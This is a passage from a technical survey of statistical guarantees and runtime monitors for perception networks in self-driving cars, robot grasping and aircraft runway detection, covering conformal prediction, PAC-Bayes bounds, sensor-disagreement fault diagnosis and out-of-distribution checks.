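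Suppose the developers of the pedestrian camera have 199 recorded failures from separate trips and want a miss rate of at most 5%. A monitor gives each failure a danger score, where higher means more dangerous. (Luo and colleagues use a safety score, which runs the other way.) The threshold then follows in four steps:

1. Sort the 199 scores from lowest to highest.
2. Imagine adding the next failure, whose score nobody knows yet. Exchangeability means that it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the new order.
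3. A miss rate of 5% allows misses in 10 of the 200 places. The monitor should miss the next failure only if it lands in one of the 10 lowest.
4. The next failure lands there exactly when its score is below the tenth-lowest recorded score. The monitor therefore raises an alarm at that score or above.

The chance of a miss is 10/200, or 5%. In general, with n recorded failures and a target miss rate of ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. Luo and colleagues state a slightly weaker limit of ε + 1/(n + 1), because their version can round up. They break ties between scores at random.

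The calculation uses only the order of the scores, not their size. It also uses no data from safe situations, so the limit still holds if failures become more or less common, as long as they remain the same kind of failure.

If ε(n + 1) is below 1, k is zero and the monitor has to raise an alarm every time. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 recorded failures, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. Because n counts failures rather than frames or trips, a network that failed on one trip in a thousand would need about ten million trips to produce 9,999 independent failures. Each improvement to the network would make failures harder to collect.

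Luo and colleagues prove that any warning rule that relies on the order of the scores must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε, where n is the number of failures and ε is the wanted miss rate. With 199 failures and a wanted miss rate of 1 in 10,000, at least 98% of safe situations would set off an alarm.

### Driving and grasping experiments

Luo and colleagues first tested a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. The program Trajectron++ predicted where other road users would move, and the score was the predicted distance to the nearest one, adjusted so that those straight ahead counted as closer. A situation counted as unsafe if the true distance later fell below a set value. Any unsafe situation was a "failure", whatever its cause, and a miss was a failure without a warning.

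The recordings came from nuScenes, which has 952 usable scenes from Boston and Singapore, and from about 16,000 scenes published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. Luo and colleagues picked one trajectory at random from each scene, because trajectories within a scene depend on each other. This left 50 to 70 unsafe examples for setting the threshold on nuScenes and about 50 on the Lyft data. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within its limit in every setting, and the average false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

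The second test used a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will manage to pick up an object. With the limit on misses set at 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With a limit of 10%, it missed 10% and the false alarm rate fell to 4%. A poor score increases false alarms but doesn't push misses over the limit. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

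These experiments confirm that the method works when its assumption holds, which their design ensured. In the driving tests, Luo and colleagues pooled and shuffled all the scenes before dividing them, so the failures used to set the threshold and those used to test it came from the same mixture of streets. Setting the threshold in Boston and applying it in Singapore would have been a harder test.

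### Limits for one particular dataset

The 5% limit applies to the average miss rate over all the datasets the developers might have collected, so the rate for the one they have can be higher. If failures are independent and the threshold is set at the tenth-lowest of 199 scores, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for about 46% of possible datasets and exceeds about 7.8% for one in twenty. On the Lyft data, Luo and colleagues' results at a limit of 6% had a variance of 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, although they consider the variation in their results very low.

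Conformal prediction can work with few failures because its limit is an average over lucky and unlucky datasets. With 30 failures, it gives a limit of 1/31, or about 3%, on the miss rate. Developers who want 95% confidence in their own threshold get a weaker limit from the same data. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all 30 failures may still have a miss rate of 10%. With 199 failures and a 5% limit, these developers would have to set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures instead of 9,999.

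Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, raise the same objection to conformal prediction and use a different theory. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the error of a trained predictor with high confidence for the dataset at hand. It treats training as a move from one probability distribution over predictors, P, to another, Q. Here each predictor is a neural network, and P and Q are Gaussian distributions over its internal weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

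average error in new environments ≤ average error in training + √{ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) }

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far training has moved the distribution from P to Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as the predictor adapts to its training data, so the margin is larger for a predictor that might have memorised its examples. If the divergence is 10 and δ is 1%, the margin is 3.2 percentage points with 10,000 environments and 30 points with 100. P must not depend on the N environments, so Farid and colleagues trained it on separate environments.

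Each complete run of the robot counts as one trial, because the theory requires independent trials. An error is a run in which the predictor either misses a failure or raises a false alarm.

In one experiment, a drone flew between obstacles using depth images, and the predictor had to stop it before it crashed, which took half a second, or ten images. In the other, a robot arm picked up mugs using three versions of its controller, which failed in about 12%, 22% and just under half of attempts. Farid and colleagues trained everything in simulation, then repeated the tests on real machines.

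| Task | Guaranteed limit on errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on the real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best controller | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle controller | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, worst controller | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The limits were within three percentage points of the error rates measured in simulation. On the real arm, the middle controller's predictor was wrong in 13.3% of attempts, slightly above its limit. Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of attempts and the differences between simulated and real images may explain the excess. The guarantee covers only simulated environments, because the training data came from them. The predictor caught all 11 failures in the real drone flights, which is encouraging but still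 compatible with a miss rate of 24%.

A limit on total errors also does not guarantee that a monitor is useful. With the best mug controller, a predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong in only about 12% of attempts, not far above the guaranteed limit of 8.7%. Farid and colleagues construct an example in which failures make up 12.5% of cases and the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure, even with unlimited data. They therefore derive a second limit that weighs misses and false alarms separately, and in simulation it followed the observed rates closely. How tight this limit is depends mainly on how many examples of the rarer outcome are in the data.

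Rare failures remain a problem for both limits. Farid and colleagues say that useful guarantees may require very large amounts of data when the success rate is, for example, 99.9%. At that rate, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be wrong in only 0.1% of runs. With 10,000 environments, the margin in the formula is more than two percentage points, even if training has not moved the distribution.

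### Averages over many conditions

Even a limit that holds for the developers' own dataset applies only to the average over all failures. If 2% of the pedestrian camera's failures happen in fog, the monitor could miss every one of them and still meet a 5% limit by catching enough of the others. The limit therefore doesn't assure a driver in fog that the monitor will catch 95% of the failures there.

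The average miss rate also depends on the mix of conditions. In the earlier day and night example, a tenth of the recorded frames but 55% of the recorded failures came from night-time driving. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of daytime failures and 8.3% of night-time failures, which meets the overall target of 5%. If customers do half their driving at night, 92% of failures will happen at night and the overall miss rate will rise to 7.7%.

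Developers could set a separate threshold for each condition, so that the limit holds in fog as well as overall. They would then need recorded failures from every condition, at least 19 each for a 5% limit, and would have to know the conditions in advance. Luo and colleagues leave such limits, including one that holds whether or not it is raining, to future work.

Misses may also cluster, because the conformal limit applies to each failure separately and one miss can make the next more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to individual drivers, who will rarely face more than one collision. A company with a large fleet has more reason for concern, because many of its cars could enter the same fog at once.

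### When new failures differ from recorded ones

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much of a conformal guarantee can be lost when exchangeability fails. In this branch of statistics, "coverage" means the share of cases where a predicted range contains the true value. For a warning system, it corresponds to the share of failures caught, and is unrelated to whether a monitor's data covers normal operation.

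Their result uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the n recorded failures and the new one are independent, and dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of recorded failure i and that of the new failure, then

increase in miss rate ≤ 2(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

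With 199 recorded failures and a distance of 0.03 for each, the miss rate can rise by at most 6 percentage points, so a rate of 5% could become 11%. In this example, all the recorded failures come from a single distribution, so a simpler argument lowers the limit to 8%, because no event can gain more than 0.03 in probability. A difference of three percentage points would be hard to notice in 199 failures, but under either limit it could increase the miss rate by more than half.

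The distance can be calculated from the scores alone, which usually makes it much smaller than the distance between whole images. For example, a new style of road marking may change every image without changing how the monitor scores failures. The limit can also be far too pessimistic. In the day and night example, the share of night-time failures rose from 55% to 92%, a distance of up to 0.37, but the miss rate rose by only 2.7 percentage points.

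Developers can rarely calculate the distance before deployment, because it compares recorded failures with failures that have not happened yet. To estimate it, they would need a sample of failures from the new conditions, which they could use to set a new threshold instead. They also cannot tell in advance whether the miss rate will rise or fall. Barber and colleagues give the example of data whose random variation changes over time. If the variation grows, the method misses more than intended, and if it shrinks, the method becomes overcautious.

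None of these guarantees apply when an adversary picks an input because the monitor will miss it, since that input does not come from the population that produced the recordings.

### Reweighting data and adjusting thresholds

Barber and colleagues propose giving more weight to recorded cases that probably resemble the next one, such as recent ones. On records of electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The engineers must fix the weights in advance, and low weights reduce the effective amount of data. If each of the 199 failures counted for 1% less than the one after it, together they would count as much as about 86 failures at full weight. If each counted for 10% less, they would count as much as only 9, and the monitor could meet a 5% limit only by raising an alarm every time.

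Another method, from 2019, calculates the weights from the inputs. If night images are five times as common in operation as in the recordings, each recorded night image counts five times. The method requires that the relation between images and failures is the same in operation as in the recordings, and that engineers know, at least approximately, the ratio of the image densities in the two settings. Density models for images have the weaknesses described earlier, and weighting cannot account for a condition that never appears in the recordings.

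Some newer methods adjust the confidence scores instead. Roschewitz and colleagues tested one that lowers a network's confidence when an image's features lie far from those of familiar images. It improved calibration considerably on mammograms, made it worse in some tests on tissue slides, and had little effect on many of the other datasets. The method relies on the network being overconfident on unfamiliar images, which is not always true. *Beyond Accuracy* had more success replacing a network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can become less certain away from its training data. This roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with little change in accuracy.

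Online methods adjust the threshold during operation. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed one in 2021 that compares the error rate so far with the target. The system then warns more readily after too many misses and less readily after too few. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies adaptive conformal prediction to reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from the observed results of its actions. Such methods don't require exchangeability, but they control the error rate only over a long run of cases. They also correct for misses only after they happen, so a car that enters fog for the first time still has the threshold it learned in clear air.

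They also need feedback on each miss. An electricity forecast can be checked against actual consumption within hours, but if a camera misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the system receives no correction. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes a similar difficulty with an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. The paper proposes monitoring whether the assumptions behind the vehicle's safety proof still hold, for example that its obstacle detector misses nothing, but the vehicle can observe its surroundings only through its own sensors. To detect a missed pedestrian while driving, a car would need a second source of information, such as a lidar that detected her when the camera did not.

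## Comparing sensors to find faults in a simulated self-driving car

Automated cars usually carry cameras, lidar and radar, and fusion software combines their detections into one list of obstacles. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that fusion can hide the fact that a sensor has degraded, and which one. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built a monitor that uses disagreements between sensors to work out which component is wrong. They tested it on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. The monitor needs only the outputs of Apollo's components, so it works the same way whether those components are neural networks or conventional programs.

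### Building the diagnostic graph

The part of Apollo that they monitored has four modules. Three detect obstacles, each from one sensor (camera, lidar or radar), and the fourth fuses the detections. Every module produces a list of obstacles, which can contain three kinds of error:

- misdetection: the list lacks a real obstacle or includes one that isn't there
- misposition: an obstacle is more than 2.5 metres from its true position
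- misclassification: an obstacle has the wrong class, such as car instead of cyclist

Each module also has one failure mode of its own, such as an unfamiliar image for the camera network. That makes 12 failure modes for the lists and 4 for the modules, or 16 in all. A fault is a failure mode that is active at a given moment.

The four lists form six pairs, and each pair has one test for each of the three kinds of error, which gives 18 tests. The misdetection test counts the obstacles in each list that are in the area both sensors can see and within five metres of a drivable lane, and fails if the counts differ. The other two tests match the obstacles in the two lists by distance. One fails if matched obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart, and the other fails if they have different classes.

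A failed test shows that at least one list is probably wrong, but not which one. A passed test is even weaker evidence, because two sensors that miss the same cyclist have equal counts.

A diagnostic graph has a node for each failure mode and a node for each test, with lines connecting each test to the failure modes it can reveal. For example, the camera–lidar misdetection test connects to misdetection in the camera list and in the lidar list. Other nodes hold prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its list contains an error. Engineers must name the failure modes in advance, although they can add an "unknown" failure mode to any module.

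### From test results to the most probable faults

A factor graph turns this structure into probabilities. Each node for a test or a piece of prior knowledge gives a number that depends on which of its failure modes are active. The product of these numbers measures how well a given set of faults explains the test results, and the monitor reports the set with the largest product.

Antonante and colleagues describe the tests with a "noisy-OR" formula. If dᵢ is the probability that a test detects failure i, and aᵢ the probability of a false alarm when failure i is absent, then

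P(test passes) = product of (1 − dᵢ) over active failures × product of (1 − aᵢ) over inactive ones

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each have a 10% chance of missing an obstacle ahead, and a separate test compares each pair. Let every dᵢ be 0.9 and every aᵢ be 0.02. A test passes with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.960 if neither sensor missed the obstacle, 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 if one did, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if both did.

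Now the camera–lidar and camera–radar tests fail, while the lidar–radar test passes. If only the camera is at fault, the prior probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 and the probability of these results is 0.902 × 0.902 × 0.960 = 0.781. The same calculation for every possible set of faults gives:

| Sensors at fault | Prior probability | Probability of these results | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
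| None | 0.729 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 1.6% |
| Camera | 0.081 | 0.781 | 0.0633 | 95.0% |
| Lidar alone, or radar alone (each) | 0.081 | 0.0035 | 0.0003 | 0.4% |
| Camera and one other (each) | 0.009 | 0.0875 | 0.0008 | 1.2% |
| Lidar and radar | 0.009 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 0.00001 | 0.01% |

The camera is by far the most likely to be faulty, because both failed tests involved it. Apollo's 16 failure modes give 65,536 possible sets of faults, so the monitor uses an approximate search, which took about 0.8 milliseconds on average. The monitor learns the numbers in the graph from examples with known faults.

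The share for "lidar and radar" is low because the formula treats two misses as two separate chances for the test to fail, which makes the test less likely to pass when both sensors miss than when only one does. But if both miss the same obstacle, their counts agree and the test should pass. If it passed 96% of the time in that case, the camera's share would fall to 88%, and the share for "lidar and radar" would rise from 0.1% to about 10%.

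### Results in ten scenarios

Antonante and colleagues designed ten scenarios to stress-test Apollo. In one, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. Others involve an overturned truck, a cyclist at a junction, traffic cones in the lane, cars that cut in, and two turkeys on the road. They varied the time of day and added rain and fog. They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds and collected 1,650 diagnostic graphs, using 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing. The simulator supplied the true positions of all obstacles.

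Two simple rules serve as baselines for the factor graph. When a test fails, one rule attributes the fault to both lists, and the other attributes it only to the list from the less reliable source. The second rule uses a fixed ranking of reliability, which runs from highest to lowest as radar, fusion, lidar and camera. Both rules raise an alarm whenever any test fails. In the table, "identification" is the share of correct answers about individual failure modes, and "detection" is the share of correct answers about whether any fault existed.

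| Method | Identification | Detection, lists | Detection, modules | Detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30% | 88.48% | 64.85% | 76.67% |
| Blame both lists | 84.85% | 89.09% | 89.09% | 89.09% |
| Blame the less reliable list | 92.39% | 89.09% | 89.09% | 89.09% |

The factor graph was best at identification, but a fixed ranking of the sensors came within one percentage point of it. Its accuracy of 93.3% is high partly because most failure modes are inactive at any moment. If one list contains one error, two of the 16 failure modes are active, one for the list and one for its module, so a monitor that reported no faults would still be correct on the other 14, or 87.5%. The factor graph's precision, the share of reported faults that were real, was 85.2%. Its recall, the share of real faults that it reported, was 67.1%, so it missed about a third of them.

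The simple rules were better at detecting faults. Antonante and colleagues explain that the factor graph may treat a failed test as a false alarm. In the three-sensor example, if only the camera–lidar test fails, "no fault" has a probability of 66%, and a fault in the camera alone or the lidar alone has a probability of about 17% each. The factor graph therefore reports no fault, while the simple rules raise an alarm. Choosing the single most probable explanation can even miss a fault that probably exists. If each sensor missed obstacles 20% of the time, "no fault" would still be the most probable explanation at 46%, although the probability of some fault would be 54%.

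The factor graph was almost as good as the simple rules at detecting that a list was wrong, but much worse at detecting that a module had failed, which accounted for nearly all of its shortfall. The tests examine only lists, so they provide only indirect evidence about modules. Accuracy on lists matters more for deciding whether to slow down, because the planner uses the lists. Engineers need to know which modules failed to decide what to repair.

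The test conditions were favourable in two ways. About half of the training samples contained a failure. Failures are much rarer in ordinary driving, so a larger share of alarms would be false there. The samples were also split at random between training and testing, so a test sample could come from 0.3 seconds before or after a training sample.

### Limits on the number of mistakes

Antonante and colleagues calculate a statistical limit on how many failure modes the monitor gets wrong. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

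expected mistakes per sample ≤ observed mistakes per sample + N_f √[ln(2/δ) / (2|W|)]

where N_f is the number of failure modes and |W| the number of samples. With 16 failure modes, 165 samples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 16 × √(3.69/330), or about 1.7 mistakes. The factor graph got 6.7% of the failure modes wrong, which is about 1.1 per sample, so the limit is about 2.8. Reducing the added term to 0.1 would take about 47,000 samples.

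Like the earlier limits, this one applies only to an average over the distribution of faults that produced the samples, and results varied widely between scenarios. In a version of the monitor that combined two successive time steps, the factor graph identified every list error when a car cut in from the left, but only 34% of list errors in the lane with traffic cones. The limit therefore applies to future driving only if traffic cones, cut-ins and all other conditions cause faults as often there as in the simulator.

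The samples must also be independent, but samples taken 0.3 seconds apart are not. If the 165 samples contained only as much information as 30 independent ones, the added term would be about 4.0. The formula also gives every mistake equal weight, so missing a pedestrian counts the same as classifying a parked van as a car.

Diagnosability is a different kind of guarantee, which requires no data. A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always determine exactly which failure modes are active, provided that no more than κ of them are. The idea comes from research in the 1960s on computers whose processors test each other. For Apollo, κ depends on what engineers assume about the tests:

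| Assumption | Test result | κ |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Fails exactly when at least one of its failure modes is active | 5 |
| Weak-OR | As above, but may pass if all of its failure modes are active | 3 |
| Weaker-OR | Passes if none is active, and may pass or fail otherwise | 0 |

Under the OR assumption, a passed test rules out all the failure modes it checks. Weak-OR allows two sensors to make the same mistake, so a passed test means that either both lists are right or both are wrong. Some sets of four or five faults can then produce the same results as other sets. Under Weaker-OR, a passed test doesn't rule out any failure modes. All 18 tests might pass when there is a single fault, just as they would with no fault, so κ falls to zero.

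Comparing counts cannot meet the OR assumption, because both counts can be wrong by the same amount. It comes closer to meeting Weak-OR, which requires a test to fail whenever exactly one of its two lists is wrong, but a camera that misses one obstacle and reports another that isn't there can still pass the count test. In their experiments, Antonante and colleagues also tried a monitor that searched for the smallest set of faults consistent with the failed tests. It used the Weaker-OR assumption, so its results came with no guarantee of this kind.

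### A deer that the camera and lidar missed

In another scenario, which was not used in training, a deer crosses a straight road in front of the car. The radar detects the deer but the camera does not, so the camera–radar test fails and the monitor correctly identifies the camera as faulty. The alarm comes 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car, travelling at 8.43 metres per second, needs only 1.4 seconds to stop.

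As the car gets closer, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. Neither the lidar nor the camera detects it, so the count test for those two sensors compares zero with zero and passes. The tests involving the radar no longer cover the deer's location. The monitor therefore stops reporting a fault for a few metres, until the deer comes back into the radar's view.

In ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. A car that braked at the first alarm and stayed stationary would have avoided the deer. But the alarm later cleared even though the danger had grown, so a car that then resumed driving might still have hit the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could keep a record of detected obstacles, since a deer that leaves a sensor's view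 has probably not disappeared. This would help only if some sensor had detected the deer earlier.

The two detectors that missed the deer were both trained networks, whereas Apollo uses the radar's own detections. The experiment does not show why the networks failed, but Antonante and colleagues warn that two classifiers trained on similar data can make the same error without any test revealing it. If neither network's training data includes deer, adding the second network does little to help detect them.

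Real sensors often miss the same objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from the nuScenes driving data.

| Distance from the car | Only one detector missed it | Both missed it | Both, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 31.0% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
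| Up to 10 m | 23.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 34.1% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 34.6% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 22.6% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Comparing the two detectors can reveal a miss only when one of them detected the object, and about as many objects were missed by both as by only one. The last column is calculated from each detector's own miss rate, assuming their misses are independent. Distance explains part of the gap between the last two columns, since distant objects are hard for both sensors. But even within 10 metres, both detectors missed an object nearly twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. The percentages depend on the detectors used, and stronger ones would miss fewer objects.

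### From faults to collision risk

Many faults don't affect safety, and a monitor that stopped the car for every fault would make it almost unusable. If the car overlooks a vehicle in a side street the car has already passed, it can keep driving. In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a missed hazard leads to a serious accident in states that need fast braking but only a minor one in states that need slow braking.

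Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore estimate how much a detected fault adds to the risk of the car's current plan. Their method has three steps:

1. A fault monitor, such as the diagnostic graph, identifies what is wrong.
2. A scene generator proposes alternative versions of the surroundings. If the camera missed something that the radar detected, the alternatives contain an obstacle at that position, perhaps a car in some versions and a pedestrian in others.
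3. A prediction program simulates how everyone might move, both in the scene that the car perceived and in the alternatives, and assigns each simulated future a risk score based, for example, on the time left before a collision.

Let A be the score in the perceived scene and B the score in an alternative. The relative scenario risk is

P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

the probability that the alternative exceeds a risk level θ when the perceived scene does not. The method sets θ at a high percentile p of the scores in the perceived scene, so that the threshold adapts to the traffic. A busy junction has a higher θ than an empty road.

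The two scores are related because most of the scene is the same in both, but the program samples them separately, so the samples don't show how the scores vary together. The program therefore uses copulas, functions that describe the dependence between random quantities, to calculate the lowest and highest risk compatible with the samples. It raises an alarm only if the lowest risk exceeds a threshold, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

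The condition for raising an alarm is demanding. With 1,000 samples, 90% confidence and p = 0.95, the sampling margin is about 0.039. The monitor first finds the score that 98.9% of the samples from the perceived scene do not exceed. It raises an alarm only if fewer than about 5.6% of the samples from the alternatives are at or below that score. At p = 0.99, the first step would need a score that 102.9% of the samples do not exceed, which is impossible. The published guarantee therefore does not seem to cover p = 0.99, the setting that gave the best results.

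The test used 100 hand-designed scenarios based on NuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a simulator, and 24 of them ended in a collision. At p = 0.99, the monitor raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 and in 5 of the other 76, for a precision of 81% and a recall of 92%. The alarm came 4.72 seconds before the collision on average, though the median was only 3.03 seconds. A simpler monitor that compared collision probabilities had the same recall but a precision of only 28%.

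These results depend on the scene generator including the true scene among its alternatives. Antonante, Veer and colleagues argue that it does if at least one module is correct. In the deer scenario, this condition fails while the camera and lidar both miss the animal and the radar cannot detect it. No test fails then, so nothing prompts the generator to add a deer. The condition is a form of the assumption that recorded data covers normal operation, applied to scenes a program can generate instead of scenes engineers have recorded.

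The monitor can also miss a danger even when the true scene is among the alternatives. Suppose the generator gives a 50% probability to a real deer and 50% to a false radar echo. If only the deer makes the plan dangerous, at most half of the samples are risky. The monitor would not raise an alarm, because at p = 0.95 it needs roughly 94% of the samples to be risky. The statistical guarantee applies to the risk in the generator's scenes, not to how often such scenes occur on the road.

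The experiment did not test this part of the method. The researchers produced the alternatives by adding small random errors to the true scene from the simulator, for example with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in position. Every set of alternatives was therefore centred on the truth. They left for future work a complete monitor with a generator that works from raw sensor data.

### Newer approaches to fault diagnosis

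Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) object in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* that diagnostic graphs rely on redundant sensors, which can be costly. Their monitor predicts the test results that each possible fault would produce and compares them with the actual results. One test counts the distinctive points that a camera can track. The count drops when the lens is damaged, but also when the camera faces a blank surface. To distinguish such causes, the monitor can make the robot move. In a simulated asteroid mission, a spacecraft turned to face a direction in which the possible faults would produce different test results.

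This approach does not need a second sensor, but engineers must create each fault in a controlled environment to obtain the predictions, so the monitor can recognise only the faults they have listed and reproduced. Han and colleagues also assume that only one fault is active at a time. A graph for a car with several sensors would have to allow simultaneous faults to represent a camera and a lidar that miss the same deer for different reasons.

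Other recent work diagnoses failures after they happen. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives each component a contract that states what it assumes and guarantees. When a simulated car entered a junction out of turn, engineers had to check only 7.6% of the component-level terms to find that the perception component had not detected the other cars. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Zoox has introduced a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of the whole vehicle and coordinates its redundant subsystems.

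Better test data could show how such monitors handle faults that several sensors share. Possenti and colleagues have published 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity and label every affected frame. The routines include combinations of faults, which earlier collections mostly left out. Cao and colleagues map how reliable the camera and lidar are at each position around the car, and engineers can inspect this map before deployment. The map accounts for distance, direction and lidar point density, but not for weather or lighting, because the datasets do not record how these affect individual objects.

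## Three kinds of monitor for cameras that guide landing aircraft

Comparing sensors works only if a second sensor can perceive the same thing as the first. A landing aircraft that finds the runway with a camera may have no such second sensor, and Dario and colleagues note that vision tasks of this kind have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. They built three monitors that don't need a second sensor. The ODD monitor uses the aircraft's flight data to check whether the aircraft is where the system's designers intended it to be. The OOD monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images, and the OMS monitor checks the network's internal values for signs that it has made an error.

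### Unfamiliar images and actual errors

Safety depends on whether a monitor catches the network's errors, but researchers often score monitors by how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues tested how much scores on these two tasks differ. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make a network fail. Using two network designs with each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

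They began with a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Nobody can build one, but they could simulate it because they knew where each image came from. On new kinds of object it never raised a false alarm, since a network cannot correctly classify an object that belongs to none of its classes. But in the median scenario it caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest happened on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

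Even 93% may be too high, because the figure depends on the mix of test images. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones. A test with 10,000 images of each kind would produce 10,500 errors, and the perfect detector would catch 95% of them. With only 100 unfamiliar images and 10,000 familiar ones, the network would make 600 errors and the same detector would catch 17%.

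Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on how the monitors were scored. One called Outside-the-Box caught the most errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. The researchers therefore recommend scoring monitors on how well they catch the network's errors.

### How the runway monitors work

Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, to draw a box around the runway in synthetic images from Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views of real places. They trained it on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network makes an error if it misses the runway, or if the area its box shares with the correct box is less than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. For example, a box of the right size is an error if it sits a fifth of its width too far to one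 side.

The ODD has four conditions. The runway has distinctive markings, it is fully visible, the weather is clear and it is daytime, and the aircraft is inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. Six ranges define the cone:

| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
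| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The ODD monitor rejects an image if any of these values is out of range. Engineers can verify such simple rules, which is an advantage over the other two monitors. In flight, the values would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, which have measurement errors, but in the experiment the monitor used the exact values stored with each image. The monitor checks only the cone, because the dataset has no weather information, so a foggy image passes if the aircraft is inside the cone, even though fog is outside the ODD.

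The OOD monitor uses a method from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. It reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- brightness, the average grey value of the pixels
- saturation, the average strength of the colours
- entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 possible grey values
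- edges, the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change in brightness

The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ divided by its maximum of 8, where pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey value i. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1/8.

Engineers then fit a beta distribution to the training images' values for each property. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to x^(a−1)(1−x)^(b−1), where a and b set the centre and width. The monitor accepts only the middle range of each distribution and rejects an image if any of its four values falls outside the range for that property. For example, if brightness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the middle 99% runs from about 0.3 to 0.7.

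Four curves are far easier to fit and inspect than the density models of whole images described earlier. However, the monitor has no information about what the picture shows, so a motorway photographed in ordinary light would pass. An unusual combination of values, such as high brightness with low saturation, would also pass if each value were acceptable on its own. Torens and colleagues address such combinations with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the properties vary together.

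The OMS monitor examines the values in the network's last layer before the output. For every correct detection in the training images, engineers record these values as a point in a space with one dimension per value. They group the points and enclose each group in the smallest possible box, recording only the lowest and highest value in each dimension. When the network later detects a runway, the monitor accepts the detection only if its point lies inside one of the boxes. This check is fast, and the network needs no retraining. *BAM* (2024) adds similar monitors to another type of object detector, also without retraining.

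Guérin and colleagues suggested leaving out the incorrect detections. Misclassified training images tend to lie far from the others, so a box that includes them also encloses a lot of empty space. In the 54 scenarios, leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that marked a real error stayed at about 68%.

### Errors caught and correct outputs lost

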